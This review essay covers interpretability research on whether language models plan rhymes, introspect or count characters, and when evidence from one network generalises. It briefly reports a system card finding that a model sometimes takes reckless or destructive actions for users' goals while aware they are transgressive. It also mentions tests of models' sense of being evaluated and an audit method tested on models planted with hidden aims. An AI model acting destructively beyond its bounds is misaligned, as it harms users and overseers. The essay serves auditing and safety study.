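1. **Finding the features.** They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and traced back from the word "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, the token for the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.
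2. **Suppressing the plan.** When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The middle of the line changed as well as the end, which is what we would expect if the model writes towards a chosen word.
3. **Moving the intervention.** They suppressed both words' features and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, trying this at one token after another. It affected the final word only at the newline.
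4. **Trying other poems.** They injected a planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

The 70% is how often Haiku followed an artificial plan, which is different from how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggested that their transcoder may have missed some features or that the model may not always plan.

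Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the original study doesn't report how strongly the features were pushed, or how likely the injected words were without the push. Anyone repeating the experiment on an open model has to guess the strength.

### Steering and patching at the newline

Maar and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. They averaged a model's activity over 85 first lines that end in one rhyme, such as "-ing", and over 85 that end in another, such as "-ight". The difference between the two averages gives a steering vector:

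v = 1.5 × (average for "-ight" lines − average for "-ing" lines)

They then added v to the model's activity at a single token and had it write the second line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues ran this test on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them, though less well in a few that were poor at rhyming. Steering at the newline, the position that mattered in Haiku, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

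Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar result with activation patching. They replaced a model's activity at one token, in every layer, with its activity on a line that ends in a different rhyme. For example, they swapped activity between "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They counted how often the model then rhymed with the other line:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
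|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only one of the 14 models tested in which replacing the newline's activity changed the rhyme more than 7% of the time. The percentages are rough because each comes from five pairs of lines with 20 completions per pair. But two teams using different methods both picked out Gemma-3-27B, so the result is unlikely to be an accident.

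Ma and Rui could also trace how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, the rhyme depends on activity at the last word, but at about layer 30 of 62 it starts to depend on activity at the newline instead. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of this transfer. Patching only what those heads carry from the last word to the newline changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing all activity at the newline in the best single layer.

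Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenisation doesn't explain it either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma models keep them separate. But the newline had no effect in Gemma-3-12B. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma-3-27B differs.

They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme from a network's activity. In the largest model of each of the three families, the probes did much better at the newline than at the next token. So Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B have information about the rhyme at the newline, but changing that information hardly affects what they write. Researchers who used only probes would have concluded that all three families plan the rhyme at the newline.

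### A replication at a different token

Jacopin's first paper originally presented its results as a replication of the Haiku finding. It used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with publicly available transcoders. One prompt was a four-line poem that ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage", with the final word missing. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", trying each token in turn. The probability of "around" jumped to 46% when this was done at the last token, but stayed at about 5 in 100 million at every other token.

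The graph for Gemma 2 2B has a single sharp spike, like the one for Haiku, but it is at the final token of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Haiku's spike was at the newline, several words before the rhyme. Pushing a model towards "around" just as it chooses the next word would make "around" more likely even if the model had no plan. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction saying that the paper had replicated the existence of a single effective position but not its location.

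The follow-up paper tested the newline more directly in four models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion weights. Jacopin injected the feature at the newline and ended the prompt there, so the model had to write the whole last line. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The injection's effect did not last until the end of the line, as a plan would have to.

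Jacopin then repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder, using two prompts that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Replacing the model's activity at the newline in every layer with that from the other prompt produced the other prompt's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

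### What each team counted as planning

Whether Gemma 2 2B counts as planning depends heavily on the definition of planning. Maar and colleagues count it among the models that plan, but Jacopin found no sign of a plan at its newline. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the original carrot line. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and they concluded that it improvises.

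Nainani and colleagues looked for a feature that represents a later word, such as "habit", and is active well before the model writes it. Under their strict standard, suppressing that feature early had to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove "habit" from the line. No feature met this standard, and the features for "habit" had an effect only at the final word, where they combined with others for the right sound and for the idea of compulsion in "had to grab".

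Maar and colleagues require less. They look for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line that affects both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. It can represent a whole group of rhyming words, whereas Haiku's features represented particular ones, and it can be located at the last word of the first line. Because the next line has to rhyme with that word, a model that improvises could look back at it just before choosing a rhyme, and changing the activity there would still change the rhyme. Steering there therefore doesn't distinguish planning from improvising without other evidence that the model prepared for the rhyme.

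To get that evidence, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. Every model gave a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line contains some clues to its own ending. Some of those clues may come from the subject, though. If the first line is about the night, the second probably is too, which makes "light" more likely.

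Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also tested for planning in five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They split planning into two parts. In forward planning, an early representation causes the model to produce a later word. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word.

Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. In the larger models, about 40% of lines then took the new rhyme. This is a fairly good result, because the 14-billion-weight model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time even without steering. They count the switch to the new rhyme as forward planning.

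The researchers found little backward planning. They removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and the one written under steering, and had the steered model complete both. If the steered version had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original, but the rhyme was about equally common after both.

Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain why they reached different conclusions about preparation. Hanna and Ameisen were still steering their models towards the new rhyme when the models produced the last word, and the models could probably reach that rhyme from almost any wording. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so even weak clues in the second line could affect the last word.

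Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over shorter distances. A model completing a sentence about someone who handles financial records has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest Qwen3 model they examined used features for the coming noun and usually chose "an" when it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a". Maar and colleagues also found that steering a model towards a different answer changed its choice of article.

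The table summarises the five teams' tests on rhymes:

| Test | Models | Method | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Suppressing features | An early feature for the rhyme word that also changes the words before it | None found |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1–32 billion weights | Steering vectors | A change of rhyme from steering at the end of the first line, and preparation for it | Planning in all; a clear newline effect in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
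| Hanna and Ameisen | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6–14 billion | Transcoder features | An early representation that causes both the rhyme and a suitable context | Rhyme represented early; little preparation |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6–70 billion | Probes and patching | A change of rhyme from replacing activity at the newline | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6–2.6 billion | Transcoder features; patching in one model | Features for the rhyme at the newline, and a change of rhyme from altering it | Not found |

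In most of these models, the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line, and the newline has little or no effect. The teams disagree less about these measurements than about whether to call this planning. Jacopin says Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, but Hanna and Ameisen's own conclusion is more limited. A reader who saw only Jacopin's summary would think the Haiku finding had held up better than it has.

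Two of the five teams include an author of the original study, Ameisen on one and Callum McDougall, one of Maar's co-authors, on the other, so their papers are partly a response from the original team. Neither paper disputes the Haiku result. Maar and colleagues think planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models. When they steered towards either "light" or "night", the probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

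### Absent, or missed by the tool?

A failed search can mean that the model lacks the mechanism or that the method can't detect it. Transcoders show how easily a method can fail. In Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin's best intervention for one rhyme raised the injected word's probability to 0.9% with one transcoder and to less than 0.001% with another. With the first transcoder, one choice of injected feature raised the probability to about 3.5 times its starting value, and another raised it to about 34,000 times. Because the model was the same throughout, a weak result with one transcoder and one feature is little evidence that the model lacks the mechanism.

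Jacopin also had to find features differently from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues started from a finished rhyme and traced back to the features that contributed to it. No suitable tracing software existed for the open transcoders on Jacopin's hardware, so he searched for features that push the output towards rhyming words. That search favours features that act just before a word appears, and it could easily miss a plan stored in another form.

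Negative results from other methods can be just as fragile. In his first paper, Jacopin reported that six methods without transcoders, including steering vectors, all failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. He originally concluded that planning can't be seen without a transcoder. But Maar and colleagues' steering vectors worked at the last word in every model they tried, and Jacopin has since limited his claim to the six methods as he used them.

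The patching results are better evidence that Gemma 2 2B has no plan at the newline. Patching replaces all of the activity at a token, so it doesn't depend on finding the right feature. Ma and Rui's results for Gemma-3-27B show that this kind of test can detect a plan at the newline when a model has one. Jacopin also reports the smallest effect the experiment could have detected, which is small enough to rule out anything close to Haiku's 70%.

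Nainani and colleagues' negative result on rhymes gains some support from their tests on computer code, where the same method did find planning in Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the model had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. A feature for the "1" needed later was already active when the model wrote a comma, and suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. However, the tool that supplied the method's features may have lacked the right ones for rhymes.

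The case is less settled for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Patching the newline leaves the last word of the first line unchanged, so a model that stores the rhyme in both places could still rhyme using the unaltered copy. Maar and colleagues found such a backup in Gemma 3 27B. The model could still rhyme when they stopped later tokens from attending to either the last word or the newline alone, but it did badly when they blocked both. Running the same test on Llama-3.1-70B would show whether the model uses the rhyme information at its newline as a backup or not at all.

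None of this shows that Lindsey and colleagues were wrong about Haiku. Jacopin describes the newline plan as "not recovered" in small models rather than "refuted". He estimates that Haiku may be 100 to 1,000 times larger than those models, though Anthropic hasn't published its size. The best outside support for the original finding comes from Gemma-3-27B, which carries a rhyme forward through the newline. This makes the account of Haiku more plausible, but it can't confirm that Haiku has features for "rabbit" at the newline.

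### Introspection

Lindsey later reported that Claude models have some awareness of their own internal activity. In one experiment, he added a pattern representing a concept, such as love, to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to immediately say that it noticed something and name the concept, while staying coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

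An independent researcher tried the same experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials. The model wrote normally but didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, and it named the concept but wrote nonsense when the injection was strong. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability to detect injected concepts comes from how Anthropic trains its models. That is possible, but the test covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of Llama's weights, which may have disturbed its internal activity.

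Another researcher had more success with a different experiment from the same work, in which the model is told to think about a concept, or not to think about it, while copying out an unrelated sentence. Gemma 3 27B, like Claude, represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it. The effect was much weaker than in Claude by the original measure, but clear by two others. Most Claude models also represented the concept when told not to think about it, while Gemma barely did.

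Noticing an injected thought and thinking about something on request are different abilities, so these results don't contradict each other. Combining them into a single verdict on whether "introspection" replicates would be a mistake.

### Counting characters in a line

Some findings from closed models also hold in other models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the circuits Gemma 2 2B uses to answer questions in several steps look similar to Claude's. Another example is a result that Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025, that a Claude model predicts when each line of fixed-width text will end by keeping track of how many characters it has read since the last line break.

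*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, looked for the same thing in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. The team wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters and checked whether each model predicted the line breaks. They also trained linear probes to read the character count from each layer. The probe score below is the share of the variation in the count that the best probe explained, where 1 is perfect.

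| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe score | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (all sizes for line breaks; one for the probe) | 12–20% | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |

Most of the seven open models that T-Tech probed represent the count well, but not in the same place as Claude. Anthropic found the clearest signal in Claude's first few layers, while the best layer in the open models ranged from 3 to 18.

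T-Tech also plotted how the average activity changes as the count rises. In the stronger models, it follows a smooth curve that makes about one full turn per line. The curve turns anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma 2. This is probably a result of the plotting method, which can arbitrarily flip one axis and so reverse the direction, but T-Tech treats it as a difference between the models.

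This evidence is weaker than the patching results for rhymes. T-Tech didn't alter the character count inside any model, so the probes show that the models contain the count but not that they use it to place line breaks. The rhyme information in Llama-3.1-70B was also easy to read at the newline, but changing it had almost no effect.

The results also varied widely by model. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 20% of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410M predicted 64%. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than size, since some models will have seen more text with fixed line lengths. If researchers had checked the finding only in GPT-2, the field's usual test model, they would probably have concluded that it was specific to Claude.

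## When is evidence from one network enough?

Evidence from one network is enough to support a claim about that network, or a claim that a mechanism is possible, but not a claim about how language models work in general. Much of the disagreement over single-network research is about which of these claims researchers mean to make.

Trott describes the choice using psychologists' distinction between idiographic research, which describes an individual case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. A correct list of the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses for a task can be a finished idiographic result, but nomothetic research treats GPT-2 small as a sample, so the researcher has to say which other networks it represents. Trott accepts that researchers needn't worry about whether their findings generalise if interpretability is idiographic. He thinks it is mostly nomothetic, because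 one of the field's main aims has been to find universal circuits.

Olah and colleagues, who proposed that aim, also wrote that it wouldn't be "completely fatal" to research on circuits if universality were false. They suggested that if every animal species had a completely unrelated anatomy, biologists might study only humans and a few domestic animals. Interpretability researchers would similarly study a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Research on a single network would still be useful, but each finding would be useful only as long as people used that model.

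### Showing that a mechanism is possible

One well-tested network is enough to prove that training can produce a given mechanism. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes its case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, including the one on rhymes, as existence proofs. If its account of the carrot couplet is right, at least one language model can plan ahead rather than only improvise. One network can also disprove a general rule. The discovery of a network that adds with the Pizza procedure showed that not every network adds with the Clock.

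An existence proof doesn't show how common a mechanism is. A researcher with only one copy of a network can't tell whether a mechanism forms in every copy or in one out of twenty. The problem also arises within a single network. Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. They call the examples a biased sample and say they can't guarantee that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere, so their paper doesn't show how often Haiku uses the mechanisms they describe.

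Proving that a mechanism exists also takes more access to a model than proving that an ability does. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compares what researchers can infer from closed models and from models with downloadable weights. A closed model's output can prove that it can do a task, but not establish the mechanism. Downloadable weights are only sometimes enough for that, because some questions also require the training data or code.

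### When the network itself is the subject

A developer auditing a model before release wants to know what that model does, whether or not other models do the same. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written entirely in English.

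The team investigated with a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. One learns to describe the model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. In the Russian case, the descriptions repeatedly described the user's first language as Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne". Using the descriptions, the team found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

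Testing this finding on Pythia would have been pointless, because Pythia wasn't trained on those examples. It would also be pointless to test many of the claims in system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, on a different model. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being under evaluation and measured the effect on its behaviour. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive. Evidence from another company's model wouldn't settle whether these claims are true.

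One difficulty is that the model keeps changing. Michaelov and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume a new version will behave like the old one. They cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, where performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The language fault in Opus 4.6 appeared in early versions, so an explanation of it may not describe the version that customers use. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that leading developers now release new models every few weeks or months. Olah and colleagues' hope for models that stop changing therefore looks even less realistic than in 2020.

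An audit's conclusion can concern a single network, but the audit also needs a reliable method, and the evidence for that usually comes from several networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method produces descriptions that sometimes include false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. There is still reason to take the descriptions seriously, because the team tested the method on three Claude models and on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. The team also checked individual findings in other ways, such as by inspecting the training data.

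### Studying one network in depth first

Researchers have to work out a mechanism in one network before they can look for it in others, and working it out properly takes a lot of effort. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors in one image network. One kind came from building curve detectors by setting the weights by hand, which behaved much like the trained ones. They expected patterns that recur across circuits to matter more in the long run than individual circuits, but thought researchers should first collect well-understood circuits.

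Chughtai and colleagues studied one network in detail before analyzing many more. The first network combines rearrangements of five objects. When they replaced the activity of some of its neurons with the values their proposed procedure predicted, the network's error fell by 70%. This detailed study gave them a precise hypothesis. It also made the hypothesis easier to test, because they used what they had learned to automate the analysis of the other networks.

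There is good reason to start with one network, but it doesn't justify stopping there. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that interpreting a single network is "insufficient for understanding behavior across networks", and they could show this only because they had trained more than one.

The first network also influences what researchers look for in the second. The standard list of heads in the IOI circuit comes from GPT-2 small, whose negative heads work differently from those in GPT-2 medium. Researchers who check a new network only for the heads on that list could find them all and still miss another way the network reaches the answer.

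### Rerunning automated methods on each model

If software could find the mechanisms in every new model, researchers would have less need to predict which findings carry over. Chughtai and colleagues say the field should move towards automated methods if universality is false. Software can already do this partly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each Claude model they studied. They used the one for Opus 4.6 to repeat the rhyme analysis, and also found signs of a plan at the newline in that model.

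Trott gives two reasons why a theory of generalisation would still be useful. First, it would explain what makes models alike or different, which is worth knowing in itself and a sign of progress in the field. Second, automated methods would produce huge numbers of results about individual models, so researchers would need a common vocabulary to compare them. These are good reasons for a scientist, but they will matter less to an auditor who only wants to understand the next model.

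The auditor's problem is more practical, since the method may not work on the next model. Researchers often test new methods on GPT-2 small, and success there doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. Results can also depend heavily on the tool, as when two transcoders gave very different results for the same Qwen model.

Some automated methods also rely on models having something in common. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a new model's activity using features learned from a panel of other models, then looks for patterns in the activity that those features don't explain. The study tested this by planting hidden aims, such as promoting a made-up dessert brand, in a Mistral model and a Qwen model. Features found in the unexplained activity matched the planted aims, and were on average 5 to 22 times as active on text that showed the aim as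 on comparison text.

Adapting the shared features to a new model takes a small statistical fit and a few hundred transcripts, whereas the two comparison methods retrain a full set of features for each model. This advantage probably depends on the new model sharing many features with the panel. If it shared none, the method would leave nearly all of the new model's activity unexplained, and a hidden aim would be hard to pick out.

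Automation also makes general claims easier to test. A team that can run its method on every new model can also run it on retrained copies of an old one, if those copies exist.

### General wording for results from one model

The first objection to single-network work is about how researchers describe it. Lindsey and colleagues name Claude 3.5 Haiku in their first sentence and limit their claims carefully in the text, but their title refers only to "a Large Language Model". Someone who sees only the title won't know which model they studied.

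Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers do this. The nearest figures come from Gringras and Salahshoor, who examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in areas such as medicine, law and coding. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by about 23% with each year of publication. Most of these papers test what models can do, not how they do it, so the percentage may not apply to interpretability. Some interpretability papers do name their model in the title, as Hanna and colleagues did with *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*

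Biderman and colleagues compare the problem to an older one in language research. Researchers often study models trained mostly on English but write about "language models" in general. Under the "Bender Rule", they should therefore state which languages they studied. Naming the network would be just as easy and would let readers judge how far a result is likely to apply.

### Side effects of training

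Researchers may also mistake a by-product of training for something the network needs. Some neurons in image networks respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though a network that recognises cats seems to need a cat detector. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that explains the neurons as a leftover from early training.

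Naomi Saphra, one of Biderman's co-authors, uses the same example in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She says that much research "acts as though random variation between training runs doesn't exist".

The example is a more direct argument for studying training than for studying many copies. If selective neurons form in every copy, comparing finished copies will show that these neurons are common but not whether the networks need them. Researchers had to change the training process to find that out.

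Retrained copies also help researchers test whether an internal structure and a behaviour go together. If copies with a certain attention pattern handle unfamiliar sentences better than copies without it, all else being equal, the two are probably linked. A single network is only one data point, so it can't show such a correlation.

Comparing only fully trained copies of a network can also mislead. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra describes text classifiers that her co-authors trained from different seeds. The classifiers fell into clusters that handled new examples differently. Training might have trapped some of them in a worse solution, or they might have been learning the same thing more slowly and would eventually have joined the better cluster. Checkpoints saved during training showed some runs moving to the better cluster and others settling more firmly into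 the worse one.

Saphra accepts that a finished network is enough to support some claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that a network contains certain information.

### What stays the same across training runs

Biderman and colleagues' main argument is about what a scientific theory should describe. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A theory should explain more than the cases that researchers used to develop it.
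2. Some details, such as which neurons take part in a circuit, vary between networks and during training.
3. A theory should therefore describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant. Their example of the wrong level is "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects".

Researchers can't tell from one network which details are constant, so they have to compare several.

The argument is convincing for general theories, but it doesn't establish how abstract a description should be. Almost any description holds across networks if it is vague enough. Every network that solves the IOI task must tell the two names apart, but saying so explains very little. Biderman and colleagues also acknowledge that even high-level mechanisms can vary widely between networks, in which case there may be no useful description that fits them all.

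Details that vary between seeds can also be important. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who look for patterns across seeds choose to treat the differences as noise. An auditor would pay attention to those differences, because a fault that appears in only one training run matters a great deal if the company releases the model from that run.

Biderman and colleagues argue that a useful theory of neural networks is possible despite the networks' complexity and the randomness of their training. They say that genetics and thermodynamics also deal with random processes, and that researchers can already predict a language model's overall error from its size and computing budget. Others object that safety work can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but say these don't prevent the same kinds of problem from recurring. Neither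 argument is a reason to avoid using a single network in an urgent audit.

Trott also considers the objection that generalisation is too hard to study because most developers release neither retrained copies nor checkpoints. He replies that the question is still important, and that researchers can already use collections such as Pythia and OLMo 2. He adds that even all the available models aren't a representative sample, because developers build models for commercial or research reasons. Cognitive scientists have a similar problem when they draw conclusions about people in general from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

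### How much evidence a claim needs

Readers can judge whether one network is enough by looking at what a claim is about. The table applies this to three claims about planning rhymes:

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| **This model:** "Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes." | Experiments that alter the internal activity of that version of Haiku, and an account of how the researchers chose the poems. No second network is needed. |
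| **Some models:** "Some language models plan rhymes." | The same kind of evidence from one network, if "some" means at least one. If it means several, evidence from at least two separately trained networks. |
| **Models in general:** "Language models plan rhymes." | A clear statement of which models the claim covers, tests on a varied sample of them (including different seeds, sizes and families), and a count of how many passed and failed. |

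"Language models plan rhymes" can sound like a claim about models in general, but it may mean only that some models can. If the evidence comes from one network, readers should assume the weaker meaning. Words such as "often" and "usually" need a count of cases even when the claim is about a single model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, so "Haiku always plans its rhymes" would go beyond their evidence.

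A general claim is more convincing if it correctly predicts what researchers will find in a network they haven't examined. Biderman and colleagues give the example of Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid that holds its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long, and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Other people found the moth more than four decades later. A researcher who thinks that language models in general store a planned rhyme at the newline could likewise choose some untested models, predict the result of replacing their activity at the newline, and then run the experiment. That prediction would have failed for most of the open models tested so far.

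## Why do researchers seldom study several networks?

The best-supported reasons are practical. Researchers can compare their results with circuits already found in GPT-2 small, and some other networks can't do the task under study. Incentives such as the pressure to publish something new probably matter too, but the evidence for them is mostly a few researchers' comments about their own field.

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers on why they stop at one network. In the closest survey, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (*From Insights to Actions*, 2024) asked 138 people who work on language processing how important interpretability research was, how they used it and what it lacked. Respondents wanted more standardised and robust methods, but this doesn't explain why existing studies use so few networks.

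The last column below grades the evidence for each proposed reason, not how much the reason matters.

| Proposed reason | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rechecking earns little credit | One researcher's account | Weak |
| Papers have to offer something new | Advice from an influential mentor | Moderate |
| Mapping a circuit by hand is slow | Researchers' descriptions, without recorded hours | Moderate |
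| GPT-2 small has known answers | Stated reasons, and repeated use of the same circuits | Strong |
| Newer models are more attractive | Advice and survey comments, with some evidence against | Moderate |
| A second network spoils a clean story | Examples of messy results, but no known case of anyone hiding one | Weak |
| Some networks can't do the task | Measured failures | Strong, for some tasks |

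### Little reward for rechecking

The most direct account comes from Joseph Miller, who worked with two colleagues to rebuild the experiments behind three published circuits instead of rerunning the original code. Miller says this takes a lot of time and often brings little reward. They did it mainly because the work also produced a software library.

This is one person's experience of rechecking the same networks. It probably applies to tests on new networks too, because a researcher usually has to rebuild the original experiment before running it on a second network.

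Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the IOI circuit, a circuit that fills in Python documentation in a tiny transformer, and one that recalls which sport a famous player plays, in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much of each network's performance survives when only the circuit is left working. For the IOI circuit, the score is

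score = 100% × (average logit difference of the circuit alone) / (average logit difference of the full network)

Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, but the score depended heavily on details of the test. They described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by disabling whole heads outside it, which left some connections working that weren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues cut those connections too, the average score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full network did.

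The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives a score of 100%. But if we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, which also gave the lower score on the IOI sentences.

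Some scores on single sentences were above 10,000%. A percentage can get that large when the full network hardly prefers either name, so the extremes aren't very meaningful by themselves. But the scores varied so much that the average looked reasonable even though the match was poor on many sentences.

The 87% also depended on a small sample. Wang and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its activity with its average over sentences that contain unrelated names. Miller's team reports, in a post also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that it could reproduce 87% only by averaging over about four sentences, and that the score rose when it used more. The team thinks the likely cause is a bug that divided the requested number of sentences among the sentence templates.

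The other two circuits were just as sensitive. The documentation circuit did much worse when the test kept each connection only at the tokens where the circuit is supposed to use it. The sports circuit's accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues replaced the activity outside it with activity from a single other prompt instead of an average. This result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed only to find where the network recalls the sport.

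These results add a step for anyone who tests a second network. A researcher can't compare a score of 60% in Pythia with 87% in GPT-2 small unless both come from the same test, so they may have to redo the work on GPT-2 small first.

Researchers can publish rechecks, at least when they also offer a new method. Two papers did this, though neither tested a circuit on a new network. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from its full network's. The IOI and documentation circuits failed to match their networks even on some ordinary examples of their own tasks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six circuits. The two built by hand behaved ideally, while the four discovered in trained transformers fell short of the ideal but did far better than random selections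 of components.

### The demand for something new

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and has mentored about 50 junior researchers, so his advice is a good guide to what many newcomers learn to value. His *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* describes the ideal paper as a story built on one to three specific new claims. In September 2025, he told newcomers that finding a circuit was no longer enough, and that they should use it to reveal something deeper about the model. Just reporting the IOI circuit in one more network would probably not meet that standard, but neither would just finding a circuit for a new task in GPT-2 small.

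Nanda also says that novelty means adding to what the field knows, which a good test on a new network does. He recommends replicating and extending a published result as a first project. For example, he suggests repeating a refusal study on a new model, which he calls easy because the original data still works. But these are practice projects of one to five days, and he tells newcomers not to worry about publishing them. If many people follow this advice, some tests on new networks will never be published.

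Nanda's earlier advice was also mixed. Soon after the IOI paper, he published a long list of open problems. He wrote that the field had perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and that he wanted at least 20, which favoured new circuits over old ones. But the list also included tests on new networks. One part, *Circuits in the wild*, proposed working out how GPT-Neo does the IOI task, noting that this model is the same size as GPT-2 small but seems to use its MLPs. Another part, *Understanding neurons*, suggested looking for the same ability in other models of about that size.

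At least one person took up the second suggestion. *Mech Interpretability*, a public code repository, compares how well GPT-2 small and models of similar size do the IOI task and variants of it. This is a sensible first step, but measuring performance doesn't locate a circuit.

All this is fair evidence of what one influential mentor encourages, but it doesn't show that conferences reject papers for testing an old mechanism in new networks.

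### The work of mapping a second circuit

Miller and colleagues say that uncovering circuits has historically taken researchers a lot of effort, but they don't say how many hours or weeks. For a rough sense of scale, Nanda's training programme gives a pair of researchers 12 weeks to produce a paper, and many pairs then take an extension of three to 12 months. If mapping one circuit by hand takes much of that time, few pairs could map a second.

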